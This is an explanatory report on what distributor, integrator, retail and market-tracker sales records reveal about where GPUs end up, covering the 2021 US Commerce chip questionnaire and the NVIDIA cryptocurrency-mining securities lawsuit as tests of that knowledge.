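# What distributor, system-integrator and retail sales records reveal about where GPUs end up

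## How a graphics card reaches its owner and what each seller writes down

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers built the first ones to draw video game graphics, and AI developers now use later versions to train and run AI systems. The biggest AI companies keep hundreds of thousands of GPUs in purpose-built data centres. Many others are in gaming PCs, office workstations and small servers at companies, universities and hospitals. These GPUs have usually passed through several firms, including a manufacturer, a wholesaler, and an assembler or a shop.

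Each of those firms keeps some record of the sale because it has to collect payment, reorder stock, honour warranties and meet tax requirements. None keeps it to track where GPUs end up, so the record often lacks the name or address of the person who will use the card.

### The chip, the card and the machine

To draw one frame of a game, a computer calculates the colour of millions of pixels, and the calculation for each pixel barely depends on its neighbours. An ordinary processor has relatively few powerful cores and does these calculations in small batches, while a GPU has thousands of weaker cores that work in parallel. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, and a GPU can also compute the entries of the result in parallel. NVIDIA, the largest maker, opened its chips to general calculation in 2006 with CUDA, a programming platform that, according to NVIDIA's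 *Annual Review* (2026), runs on all of its GPUs. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet, which its developer Alex Krizhevsky had trained on two gaming cards, won an image-recognition contest and set off the modern AI boom.

A graphics card is a circuit board that carries a GPU, memory and cooling. Consumer cards, which NVIDIA sells under the GeForce name, go into home PCs. Workstation cards, now sold under the RTX PRO name, go into the machines of engineers, film studios and researchers, and cost several times as much. The two kinds differ mostly in memory, error correction and software support. The GeForce RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, while the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which uses the same GPU design, has 96. A small on-premises server holds several cards, often four or eight, in a single case in the owner's building, and staff use it over the network. Some workstations hold as many cards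 as a small server, so the two categories overlap. On NVIDIA's page of sellers for its workstation products, the manufacturer Supermicro advertises workstations that take up to four cards.

This side of the market brings in a small share of NVIDIA's revenue. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* (2026), a note to its accounts for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, reports $16.0 billion from gaming and $3.2 billion from professional visualization, the workstation business. Together they made up about 9% of the year's $215.9 billion revenue, and the gaming figure includes laptop chips, console chips and a game-streaming service as well as cards. NVIDIA has since stopped publishing the two figures separately. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report for the quarter to April 2026, groups PCs and workstations with game consoles, robots, cars and mobile-phone base stations in a category called Edge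 Computing. For the quarter to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres, so Edge Computing brought in no more than about $8.2 billion, or 7%. This split does not separate large sites from small ones, because NVIDIA counts equipment for on-premises data centres as data-centre revenue.

Export controls give governments one reason to measure dispersed compute, meaning computing power in many small sites instead of a few large data centres. These controls reach into the consumer market. In October 2023 the United States extended its licensing rules for exports to China and a list of other countries to products that included the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card. An agreement between states to limit the training of the most powerful AI models would raise a harder problem, because inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply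 and cooling plant, but a few thousand cards spread over a hundred offices would show few visible signs. How much such a collection could do is disputed, since slow links between sites hold back the training of large models. A government might well decide that the small sites do not matter, but it would want at least a rough count first. Some researchers have gone further and proposed registers of chips and their transfers.

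### One card, from factory to desk

A gaming card that ends up in a flat in Leeds starts with NVIDIA, which designs the GPU but owns no chip factory. Foundries such as TSMC produce the silicon wafers, and contractors assemble, test and package the chips. NVIDIA then sells the GPU to a board partner, a company such as Asus or MSI that builds graphics cards around the chip and sells them under its own brand. The invoice for that sale lists a large batch of chips, one business customer and one factory or warehouse address. The board partner gives every finished card a product code and a unique serial number, and prints both on the box as barcodes.

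The board partner sells cards by the pallet to a distributor, a wholesaler that supplies resellers, PC builders and shops. Suppose the distributor buys 600 cards. It sells 40 to a chain of shops, 25 to a firm that builds PCs, and the rest to several dozen smaller traders. The distributor's invoice to the chain shows the product code, the quantity, the head office that will pay and the central warehouse that will take delivery. The chain's stock system then shows that six cards went to the Leeds branch. When a customer buys one at the till, the receipt shows the product, price, branch and time. If she pays by bank card, the payment firm knows whose account to charge but usually doesn't know what she bought. If she had ordered online, the shop would have her name, email address and delivery address.

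The records normally end with the sale to the customer, unless she registers the card for warranty or returns it as faulty. She can give it away or sell it without having to tell the shop. The "first known buyer" is the last person or company named in the records of the original sales chain. For the online order, that is the customer, but for an anonymous sale at the till, it is the shop chain, which never used the card.

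A workstation card often takes a longer path. The distributor sells it to a system integrator, a company that assembles workstations or servers from bought parts. The integrator throws away the retail box, fits the card into a machine and gives the machine a new serial number. It may then sell the machine through a reseller, which supplies hardware to business customers and often installs and supports it. The invoice now describes a workstation and mentions the card only in the specification, if at all. Only the integrator's build record links the machine's serial number to the card's. Anyone counting cards from the reseller's invoices has to know which cards each configuration contains and how many.

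Dedicated Computing, which is on NVIDIA's list of sellers, designs computers that other manufacturers build into healthcare and industrial products. A hospital that buys a scanner containing one of these computers may own a GPU that isn't listed on its purchase order.

Each layer is a role, and one firm can fill several. Elmtec, a British distributor on the same list, sells to resellers, and ASBIS distributes across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Scan, also British, builds workstations and runs a shop. Exxact distributes components and makes its own servers. Computacenter and Connection supply companies and public bodies, and Connection also configures machines in its own laboratory before delivery. A record from Exxact could therefore describe cards going to another trader or a finished server going to a user, and an analyst would have to find out which before adding it to a total.

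Other routes are shorter. Large manufacturers such as Dell, HP, Lenovo and Supermicro build complete machines and can sell them directly to companies. One firm then holds the build record, the customer's name and the delivery address, so its files are among the best in the trade for locating a small server. A chip maker can also sell cards from its own website, or sell equipment directly to a cloud provider or an AI developer.

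### Direct and indirect customers

NVIDIA divides its customers into direct and indirect. Direct customers buy from NVIDIA itself, and include board partners, distributors, server makers, system integrators, cloud providers and AI developers. Indirect customers buy NVIDIA products through a direct customer, and include cloud providers, AI developers, businesses and public bodies. The same organisation can therefore be both. The definition of an indirect customer would also cover a person who buys one gaming card, although all of NVIDIA's examples are organisations.

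NVIDIA's invoices show exactly how much it sells to direct customers, two of which accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue in fiscal 2026. Its figures for indirect customers, which it says often buy through several intermediaries at once, are "an estimation based upon multiple factors", including purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. NVIDIA relies on such estimates even for the indirect customers it believes each represent 10% or more of its revenue, which meant over $21 billion apiece in fiscal 2026. It is therefore unlikely to know exactly what a small buyer, such as an architect's office with four workstations, has bought.

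NVIDIA can still learn about end customers from purchase orders. On a large project, the integrator may tell NVIDIA whom the machines are for to get engineering help or a better price, and NVIDIA's engineers work with some end users before the sale. NVIDIA therefore knows more about the end customer when the order is larger, and least about dispersed compute, which is bought in orders too small for anyone at NVIDIA to discuss.

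### Counting along the chain

Sellers use a few terms for stock in motion. Sell-in is the number of units a manufacturer sells into the sales chain, whether or not they have reached a user. Sell-through is the number that leave the chain because an end customer has bought them. Channel inventory is what distributors, resellers and shops hold unsold. If one ignores returns and losses, the three fit together simply:

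channel inventory at the end = channel inventory at the start + sell-in − sell-through

If the sales channel starts a quarter with 5,000 cards in stock, receives 20,000 and sells 17,000 to end customers, it ends with 8,000. Counting all 20,000 as cards put into use that quarter overstates the number by 3,000. Adding up the sales of successive layers is a worse mistake, because the board partner's 20,000 and the distributor's 20,000 may be the same cards, counted twice in a total of 40,000.

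When a distributor sells 25 cards to a system integrator, a company that builds PCs, the distributor's records may show 25 units sold even though the cards can sit in unsold PCs for months. Whether those cards count as sell-through depends on whether the analyst treats the integrator as an end customer.

Manufacturers care about these numbers because they use them to plan production. NVIDIA lists the stock levels of distributors, integrators and other partners among the things that can lead it to misjudge demand. Suppliers ask for point-of-sale reports, in which a distributor or reseller lists what it sold, when and to whom, so that they can see past the first sale. They usually tie payments to these reports. For example, a supplier may promise a distributor a refund of £50 on every card it sells to a certain school at a special price, and the distributor has to report the sale to collect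 the refund. The distributor therefore has much more reason to report sales that earn a refund than sales that don't. It may also prefer to keep its best customers' names from a supplier that could approach them directly. The customer in a distributor's report is often another trader, in which case the report shows the supplier who bought the card next but not who ends up using it.

The table shows what each kind of seller ordinarily records about a sale. The ratings are based on a judgement of common commercial practice, not on a survey, and individual firms differ. "Usual" means that most sellers of that kind would have the field for most sales. "Occasional" means that whether they have it depends on the product, the customer or the firm. "Absent" means that the seller normally has no reason to ask for it.

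| Seller | Product code | Quantity | Serial number | Bill-to name | Ship-to address | Stated use | How long records are kept | Who else receives them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Usual | Usual | Occasional | Usual | Usual, mostly a factory or warehouse | Occasional | Tax or export period | Auditors, customs; investors see totals |
| Board partner | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual, mostly a distributor's warehouse | Occasional | Tax or export period, warranty term | Chip maker, often as totals |
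| Distributor | Usual | Usual | Occasional | Usual | Usual | Occasional | Tax or export period | Suppliers, through point-of-sale reports |
| System integrator | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Occasional | Tax period, warranty or support term | Parts suppliers, for warranty claims |
| Reseller | Usual | Usual | Occasional | Usual | Usual | Occasional | Tax period, service contract | Distributor or manufacturer, for special prices |
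| Server or workstation maker selling direct | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Occasional | Tax or export period, support term | Service contractors; chip maker on some large orders |
| Online shop | Usual | Usual | Occasional | Usual | Usual | Absent | Tax period | Payment firm, courier; market researchers see totals |
| Shop counter | Usual | Usual | Occasional | Occasional | Absent | Absent | Tax period | Payment firm, amount only; market researchers see totals |

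The bill-to name is the party that owes the money, and the ship-to address is where the carrier takes the goods. The two often differ, as when a company's accounts department pays for a machine that goes to a laboratory. Stated use is the weakest column, because sellers tend to ask about it when export law gives them reason to, and a shop assistant selling a gaming card has no form for it. When a seller does ask, the answer may be an end-use statement, a buyer's signed declaration of who will use a product, where and for what.

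How long sellers keep sales records depends mainly on the law. Exporters under US rules must keep their records for five years, and British businesses must keep VAT records for at least six. A warranty or support contract can give a seller reason to keep them longer. The Nordic server supplier Nextron, for instance, advertises a five-year warranty and free support for the lifetime of the equipment, so it has reason to keep its customer files for as long as its servers run. Shops probably keep their records only for the tax period, and a card can go on working after that.

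### How many, to whom, delivered where, in use where

A sales record can be used to answer four different questions about a batch of cards, but a good answer to one doesn't guarantee an answer to the next.

Almost every sales record shows how many units the seller itself sold, because stock and invoices have to agree. Combining records from different sellers is harder, because the same card can be counted twice and a "workstation" may hold one card or four.

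Records of business sales nearly always include a buyer's name, but that buyer may be a reseller, a leasing company or a purchasing subsidiary. Records of in-store sales often include no name. To identify end users, an analyst has to find out whether each named buyer resold the goods, and invoices seldom show this.

Delivery notes and courier files record where each shipment went. Published accounts do not, and NVIDIA's revenue by country can differ widely from where its hardware ends up. NVIDIA assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. On that basis, fiscal 2026 revenue was $149.6 billion for the United States, $42.3 billion for Taiwan, $19.7 billion for China including Hong Kong, and $4.3 billion, or 2% of the total, for all other countries, including Japan, India and all of Europe.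 The split reflects the fact that the big American cloud companies and the Taiwanese manufacturers pay most of the bills. If MSI, a Taiwanese company, buys a GPU and the finished card goes to a teenager in Leeds, NVIDIA assigns the revenue to Taiwan.

NVIDIA partly corrects for this by estimating that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Treating headquarters as location would therefore place about three quarters of that revenue on the wrong continent. The note gives no matching estimate for gaming or workstation cards. NVIDIA adopted the headquarters method only in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, saying it better represents the geography of its revenue, and restated earlier years to match. The method is reasonable for investors who want to know which countries' companies NVIDIA depends on, but it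 is little help in finding where the GPUs are.

An accurate delivery address may not show where a GPU ends up. Goods may go to a freight forwarder, an integrator's workshop, or the loading dock of a university that then distributes workstations across its departments. BCD, another firm on NVIDIA's list, supplies video-recording systems through security integrators and distributors and reports more than 170,000 systems in 91 countries. If BCD ships to the integrator, only the integrator may have the address of the building with the cameras.

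An ordinary sales record describes a single day, so it can't show where a card is in use now. Cards move with their owners, leave in office clearances and are sold second-hand. NVIDIA tells investors that resale online and on the unauthorised "gray market" makes demand hard to forecast. Some machines never had a fixed location. One Stop Systems, also among the listed sellers, makes rugged AI computers for vehicles and other mobile uses. The best evidence of present location comes from contact after the sale, such as a repair visit, a support call or an inventory that a reseller manages for its client, but it covers mainly business customers with contracts.

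The person or company using a GPU may also be renting it. NVIDIA estimates that one AI company contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue in the quarter to April 2026 by renting cloud services from NVIDIA's customers. On a smaller scale, the owner of a four-card server can rent it out over the internet. The sales record would still show the right owner and perhaps the right address, but not who was using the machine or what they were running on it.

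## Counting cards in aggregate: market trackers and the 2021 Commerce Department questionnaire

NVIDIA no longer publishes separate figures for gaming and workstation cards, so outsiders rely mostly on market research firms to learn how many cards reach the market. These firms collect sales figures from companies in the trade and sell the totals as "trackers". A tracker has the same gaps as the records behind it, so its coverage depends on which layer of the sales chain supplies them.

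### Who reports to the trackers

The best-known count is Jon Peddie Research's *Add-in Board report*, a quarterly study that costs $3,000 an issue. "Add-in board" is the trade's name for a graphics card. The firm gets its unit figures from GPU suppliers and also surveys board partners and PC manufacturers. The report breaks down the total by region, price band, market segment and make of GPU, but not by buyer.

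*The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (PC Gamer, 2026) quotes a warning from the hardware site 3DCenter that the quarterly figures count deliveries to card makers, not to shops. A "card" in the total may therefore still be a bare chip in a card maker's warehouse.

IDC, another research company, collects its data further down the supply chain, from distributors in the United States and Canada. Under an exclusive agreement with their trade association, the Global Technology Distribution Council, it gets weekly data from the largest members' sales receipts. The receipts cover more than 1,000 brands, which IDC sorts into over 200 product categories. A distributor's receipt normally includes the name of the reseller or shop that bought the goods, but IDC organises its tracker by brand and product.

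Distributors' sales of components and semiconductors rose 22.9% year over year in the second quarter of 2025. In *IT Distribution Revenues Soar to New Highs in Q2* (2025), IDC attributed the rise to GPUs, whose sales grew by more than 575%. If that percentage refers to revenue, and sales of all other components stayed flat, GPUs went from about 4% of the category to about 22% in one year. IDC said the growth came from demand for AI hardware spreading from the big cloud companies to large enterprises. That would put more GPUs in company buildings, but revenue totals don't show how many companies bought them.

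The London firm CONTEXT runs a similar panel of distributors in Europe. Its *IT Industry Update* (2020), a set of slides for a trade forum, shows how detailed the data can be. CONTEXT tracked weekly sales in each country and prices by part number, estimated how many weeks of stock distributors held, and counted the resellers that bought from them each month. It also sorted buyers into corporate resellers, small and medium resellers, retail chains, and online sellers to consumers or to businesses. In Britain and Ireland in the summer of 2020, corporate resellers accounted for about 40% of distributors' revenue and small and medium resellers for about 29%.

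None of the four trackers publishes buyers' names, and CONTEXT's reseller types are the nearest substitute. A card that goes to a corporate reseller will more often end up in an office than one that goes to a consumer website. CONTEXT's country figures are also useful. *Gaming Hardware Market Accelerates on Back of New Graphics Cards* (CONTEXT, 2025) reported steady growth in graphics card sales in Germany, Poland and Italy, a British market that had softened since August, and mid-year spikes in France around shop discounts. But the data come from distributors, and a distributor in Poland can sell to a reseller in Lithuania, so a card may not stay in the country where its sale was recorded.

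Circana covers the end of the supply chain, using point-of-sale data from American shops. Its *Consumer Technology* page advertises breakdowns by retailer, sales channel, product feature and price tier, and its *B2B Technology* page offers a weekly database that also draws on resellers. Its free rankings cover broad categories such as PCs and televisions. Of the four, Circana comes closest to measuring sell-through, though shops often don't have customers' names to pass on.

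Very little shop-level data is public. PC Gamer, in *Purported Amazon GPU sales figures* (2025), named the German shop Mindfactory as one of the few that release any. It also examined unofficial figures for Amazon's US site, which an anonymous user posts on X. They showed sales of 24,950 NVIDIA cards and 7,650 AMD cards in July 2025, but they also listed the RTX 5060 at an average of $185, when it normally sold for about $300. The list included 1,050 sales of the GeForce GT 710, a very weak old card that cost about $43. A unit count treats each of those the same as an RTX 5090, so an estimate of computing power needs sales by model.

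### From shipments to stock

The trackers measure different points in one flow, and the earlier formula for channel inventory connects them. With a correction for returns, it becomes:

closing inventory = opening inventory + sell-in − sell-through + customer returns put back on sale − units sent back to manufacturers

Suppose the channel opens a quarter with 3.0 million cards, receives 12.5 million and sells 11.5 million. It closes with 4.0 million. Sales average about 885,000 a week over the 13 weeks, and at that rate the closing stock would last about 4.5 weeks. If customers then returned 300,000 cards and shops restocked 200,000 of them, the closing stock would be 4.2 million, and customers would have kept 11.2 million.

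A small percentage error in the number of cards received produces a larger percentage error in inventory. If the channel received 12.1 million cards, 3% fewer, closing inventory in the first version falls from 4.0 million to 3.6 million, a 10% drop.

Only the 12.5 million in this example is a real figure, and outsiders would struggle to find the others. Jon Peddie Research publishes worldwide units, IDC publishes North American revenue, and CONTEXT's public statements are mostly about trends. Using the Peddie figure as sell-in also means that the stock includes whatever the board partners are holding.

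Over several years this matters less, because warehouses can absorb an extra million cards in one quarter but not in every quarter. Of the roughly 45 million cards that manufacturers shipped in 2025, all but a few per cent have probably reached a buyer by now. Shipments are therefore a fair guide to how many cards have entered use over a long period, but a poor one for the last quarter.

Graphics add-in board shipments reached 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). They then fell 9.9% to 11.2 million in the third (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). Manufacturers normally ship more in the third quarter, ahead of the holidays, and *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) puts the ten-year average at 13.6% growth.

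Peddie gave several reasons for the fall. Buyers had bought early to avoid price rises caused by AI companies' demand for memory chips, and PC makers had rebuilt their stocks in the second quarter and then held back. The shipment total doesn't distinguish cards that people bought early, which are already in their machines, from cards that PC makers stockpiled, which may still be in boxes. Gartner (2026), a research company that tracks whole PCs, had the same problem that spring. It called a 4% rise in first-quarter PC shipments "artificially inflated" because manufacturers and sellers were building up stock before expected price rises.

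### How much the estimates move

Jon Peddie Research also revises its past figures. In *Q4'25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter*, it put shipments for the last quarter of 2025 at 11.48 million. Three months later it added about 400,000 AMD units, raising the total to 11.9 million and AMD's share from 5% to 8%. PC Gamer thought this undermined the data's credibility, and noted that the firm had once counted Intel data-centre chips as gaming GPUs. Some observers had doubted the 5% from the start because AMD's gaming revenue that quarter was 22% of NVIDIA's, although both companies' figures include console chips.

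The correction raised the 2025 market total by only about 1%, from the 44.28 million cards reported in the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share* to the 44.8 million Peddie now uses. But it raised AMD's total for the quarter from roughly 600,000 to a million. A small correction to the whole market could likewise mean a large one for any small part of it, such as workstation cards in one country.

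The published arithmetic also contains slips. The headline for the second quarter of 2026 gave the rise as 10%, but 12.5 million is only about 6% more than the 11.82 million in Peddie's *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*. Perhaps the firm had since lowered its first-quarter figure.

The installed base, meaning the number of cards still in use, is much harder to estimate than shipments, but a map of dispersed compute would have to match it. Until the autumn of 2026, Jon Peddie Research's free summaries included a projected installed base for the end of the forecast period.

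| Quarter covered | Cards shipped, as first reported (millions) | Forecast yearly change in shipments | Forecast installed base (millions) | Forecast ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 8.1 | −6.0% | 119 | 2028 |
| Q1 2025 | 9.2 | −10.3% | 130 | 2028 |
| Q2 2025 | 11.6 | −5.4% | 163 | 2028 |
| Q3 2025 | 12.0 | −0.7% | 152 | 2029 |
| Q4 2025 | 11.5 | −5.9% | 172 | 2028 in the text, 2029 in the headline |
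| Q1 2026 | 11.8 | −3.3% | 183 | 2029 |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 | −2.5% | 193 | 2030 |
| Q3 2026 | 11.2 | −9.1% | Paid report only | 2028 |

The forecast for 2028 rose from 119 million, in a release that TechPowerUp reposted, to 163 million within a year. Some of that increase is justified, because manufacturers shipped nearly 10 million more cards in 2025 than in 2024, which was unexpected.

News about sales can't account for all of the increase. GraphicSpeak's *Q1’25 PC graphics add-in board shipments increased 8.5% from last quarter* (2025) put the figure at 130 million in June 2025. *Q2’25 PC graphics add-in board shipments increased 27.0% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2025) raised it by 33 million in September and changed the expected yearly decline in shipments from 10.3% to 5.4%. If shipments start at about 34.5 million cards in 2024 and decline steadily, the slower decline adds only about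 14 million cards by the end of 2028. The remaining 19 million or so must come from some other change in the model.

The next revision, *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025), is even odder because it cut the installed-base figure by 11 million, although it projected almost no decline in shipments and extended the forecast by a year.

Assumptions about how long people keep their cards are a likely reason for these swings. At 40 million cards a year, an average working life of four years means 160 million cards in use, and five years means 200 million. Sellers' records contain almost nothing on how long cards stay in use, because nobody reports throwing one away. An outsider could reasonably treat the number of cards in use as uncertain by a quarter or more in either direction, and the number in any one country as even more uncertain.

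### The Commerce Department's questionnaire

Trackers get only the data companies agree to share. In 2021, when a worldwide chip shortage was halting car production, the US Department of Commerce decided to ask the companies itself. It needed no new law, but US agencies must get approval from the White House budget office before they put the same questions to ten or more firms, and Commerce requested that approval on an emergency basis. A notice that the American Economic Association (2021) posted on 15 September gave the public two days to comment.

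The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) on 24 September, with 13 questions for companies that design, make, supply or distribute chips and another 13 for companies that use them. It asked producers and distributors which of their products had the largest order backlogs and, for each one, the past month's sales, the place of manufacture, and the top three customers with their shares of sales. It also asked how many days of stock they held of their main products. It asked users what they had bought in 2019 and 2021, how much stock they had, and what share of their orders went through distributors. Companies had until 8 November to respond and could mark answers as confidential if they also filed a public version.

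Answering the questionnaire was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that the White House might invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. *The Japan Times* (2021) reported an outcry in South Korea, where critics accused Washington of demanding trade secrets. Shen, in the *South China Morning Post*, described a debate in China, where some called the request hegemonic.

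The companies had commercial reasons to worry. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) cites a person familiar with the Korean firms' plans, who said that if the data leaked, clients could easily play chipmakers off against each other. Memory makers felt especially exposed because they sell one design to many customers. An analyst said that giving the US government the names of Chinese customers also carried geopolitical risks.

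Most of the large producers answered, but many left out their customers. Samsung withheld customer data and stock volumes and marked everything it sent as confidential, according to Kim, Kim and Jung in *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data*. SK Hynix gave its stocks by broad use, such as computers, instead of by product. TSMC left out confidential customer information, and the carmakers Hyundai and Kia reportedly decided not to answer. The packaging company ASE left most columns of its public form blank and attached a confidential file. Samsung said its contracts did not allow it to name customers and that it had discussed the omission with Commerce beforehand, as The Nation Thailand reported in *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021). The Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor withheld its backlog and the past month's sales, citing non-disclosure agreements.

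Kim and colleagues counted 189 submissions on the government's website by the deadline. Commerce later put the number of responses at more than 150, so the website may have counted some companies twice. In January 2022, Commerce published a summary, *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*. Buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021, and median demand for the chips they highlighted was up by as much as 17%. The main bottleneck was a lack of factory capacity. The scarcest types Commerce identified were mostly older, simpler chips for cars, medical devices and similar products, not GPUs.

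The five-day figure drew wide attention, but it came from only 25 chip users, according to Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, and covered only 160 components, according to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*. It is good evidence of how bad the worst shortages were, but it can't be generalized to all the chips in American warehouses.

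Raimondo had said before the deadline that she wanted to know "where the chips are going", but the published summary contained no customer names or delivery locations. Commerce may have learned more from the confidential files, but the largest producers had left customers out of those as well. Raimondo told reporters that a few answers had fallen short and that her staff would "go company by company" to get the rest (Shepardson, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*, 2022). She would not say who had failed to comply. She said the survey showed no evidence of hoarding, which is hard for outsiders to assess because Samsung had withheld its stock volumes.

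A government could send similar questions to the graphics card trade. The 2021 questionnaire took only four months from first notice to published results, and the trade's upper layers contain few enough companies for a small team to follow up with each one. The answers would probably give a decent worldwide count of units and stocks, and supply most of the values in the inventory formula.

Finding small sites would require different questions. The distributor in the earlier example bought 600 cards. If asked for its top three customers, it would name the shop chain, the PC builder and one of its several dozen small traders. Those three together probably took fewer than 100 of the cards. The other 500 or so would appear in its answer only as a total, even though its invoices show which trader bought each batch.

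## Nvidia and the cryptocurrency miners: what the maker could tell from its own sales data

In 2017 and 2018, cryptocurrency miners bought NVIDIA's gaming cards in very large numbers. NVIDIA told investors that it was difficult to say how many. Investors sued the company in 2018, alleging that it had known how much of its gaming revenue came from miners and had played the amount down. The lawsuit is the fullest public test of what a chip maker knows about who uses its gaming cards.

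A cryptocurrency network keeps a public record of payments in its own digital tokens. Miners compete to add the next block of payments by using computers to guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new tokens. GPUs are well suited to this guessing. Ether, the token of the Ethereum network, passed $400 in June 2017 and $1,400 in January 2018, and mining it became very profitable.

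In May 2017 NVIDIA launched a card for miners that was as fast as a gaming card but lacked the video functions that games need. NVIDIA reported the card's sales outside its gaming segment. That August, chief executive Jensen Huang told investors that it served "the large majority of the cryptocurrency demand", though small miners still bought some gaming cards. Ether's price collapsed during 2018, and miners stopped buying. On 15 November NVIDIA announced that leftover gaming cards were taking longer than expected to sell, and its shares fell 28.5% in two trading days.

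A district judge dismissed the investors' complaint twice. In August 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the claims against NVIDIA and Huang by two votes to one. In *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (Fletcher and Sanchez, 2023), Fletcher, writing for the majority, and Sanchez, dissenting, read the same evidence very differently. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they are specific enough for the case to continue, so neither judge was deciding what had happened.

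### What former employees described

The investors' 2020 complaint, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix*, relies heavily on former employees whom it identifies only by number. One, who had managed accounts in China for more than ten years, said NVIDIA required board partners to submit order sheets listing the buyers, models and quantities of their finished cards. By late 2016, he said, these sheets identified miners. Staff sent the data to a regional centre in Hong Kong and then to headquarters in California, where a database called the "channel support system" combined it with data from other regions.

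A second witness, who had run consumer marketing in South Asia, reportedly said that distributors and shops sent in similar reports and that NVIDIA gave partners marketing money in return. That would fit the usual practice of paying for point-of-sale reports. But a person who identified himself as this witness later swore that he had not made a number of the statements in the complaint. Fletcher did not rely on this witness in finding that the investors had a case against Huang.

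Some of the evidence doesn't depend on anonymous witnesses. Huang told investors in 2015 that "we monitor sellout in the channel literally every day", using NVIDIA's word for sell-through. In January 2018 NVIDIA changed its software licence to bar GeForce cards from data centres but made an exception for cryptocurrency processing. It evidently knew that some miners were running gaming cards on a large scale, though neither Huang's statement nor the licence shows that it knew how many.

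Sanchez thought the witnesses had too little direct knowledge of the evidence. The account manager was five levels below Huang, and the investors did not allege that he had ever opened the global database. Another witness, a product director who met Huang every month, could describe Huang's habits but not what the later sales data showed, because he left the company in May 2017, just as the mining card was coming out. Fletcher answered that Huang was known for his attention to detail, and that a chief executive was unlikely to miss the source of more than $1 billion in revenue.

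The investors also pointed to GeForce Experience, a program that came with the cards and sent usage data back to NVIDIA. Chief financial officer Colette Kress had told an analyst in early 2017 that the program let NVIDIA see that people were using its gaming products for gaming. But users chose whether to turn it on, and large-scale miners had little reason to run a program that improves game settings. Sanchez noted that the investors had not said how often miners opted in. NVIDIA could use the data to confirm that some cards were in gaming PCs, but a card that sent no data might have belonged to a miner or to a gamer who had left the program off.

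The most concrete internal document is a presentation that NVIDIA's China team prepared in September 2017. According to one slide, GeForce sales to Chinese miners had reached 1.5 million cards since January. Another slide listed ten large mining companies by name, with each owner's phone number or email address, the cards the company already used, and its expected monthly demand. NVIDIA's sales staff could therefore name some of the biggest miners, but the list probably left out people who had bought a few cards in a shop.

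A third slide showed Chinese miners buying 840,000 gaming cards and 485,878 mining cards from April to July 2017. In July alone the figures were 100,000 and 271,884. Fletcher emphasised the four-month total, which was mostly gaming cards, while Sanchez emphasised July, when 73% were mining cards. The rounding is better evidence of what NVIDIA could see than the trend is. NVIDIA could count mining cards exactly because only miners wanted them. The gaming-card figures are round, presumably because the team had to estimate which buyers were miners. NVIDIA's lawyers objected that the investors had not explained how the team made its estimates or shown that Huang ever saw them.

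The investors' figures are also inconsistent. The account manager said that miners brought in 60% to 70% of GeForce revenue in China in 2017, and that China accounted for 40% to 50% of worldwide GeForce sales. From this, the investors concluded in the complaint that Chinese miners alone accounted for about 25% to 35% of worldwide GeForce revenue. That would be roughly $690 million to $960 million of NVIDIA's gaming revenue from May to October 2017, which was about $2.75 billion. But the investors' own expert estimated gaming-card sales to miners in all countries at $428 million for the same six months. The expert had tried to err on the low side, but the gap is so wide that at least one of the figures must be a poor guide to NVIDIA's sales.

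### From guesses per second to cards sold

Outsiders could estimate mining without NVIDIA's files by measuring the computing power miners were using on each network. The usual measure is the hashrate, the number of guesses that all miners on a network make per second. Ethereum adjusted the difficulty of its puzzle so that a new block arrived about every 13 seconds, however many miners joined. Anyone could therefore calculate the hashrate from the difficulty and the time between blocks.

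If a block takes 2,600 trillion guesses on average and the network finds one every 13 seconds, the network must be making 200 trillion guesses per second. If a typical card makes 20 million guesses per second, that rate requires 10 million cards.

Prysm Group, an economic consulting firm hired by the investors, started from the same kind of data for the three most popular currencies mined with GPUs. Its method comes down to one formula:

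NVIDIA's revenue from miners = (rise in hashrate ÷ hashrate of one card) × NVIDIA's share of mining cards × NVIDIA's revenue per card

Prysm measured the rise from each quarter's highest hashrate to the next quarter's. Using the GeForce GTX 1060 as the standard card, it concluded that miners had added about 16.9 million GPUs of all makes. It credited NVIDIA with 69% of these, or about 11.7 million. At 33% below the recommended retail price, it valued them at $1.728 billion over fifteen months, or about $148 per card. NVIDIA had reported $602 million from its mining card, so Prysm attributed the other $1.126 billion to gaming cards.

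| Months | Mining card, as NVIDIA reported ($ million) | All sales to miners, Prysm's estimate ($ million) | Gaming cards sold to miners, by subtraction ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2017 | 150 | 349 | 199 |
| August–October 2017 | 70 | 299 | 229 |
| November 2017–January 2018 | 75 | 541 | 466 |
| February–April 2018 | 289 | 364 | 75 |
| May–July 2018 | 18 | 175 | 157 |
| Total | 602 | 1,728 | 1,126 |

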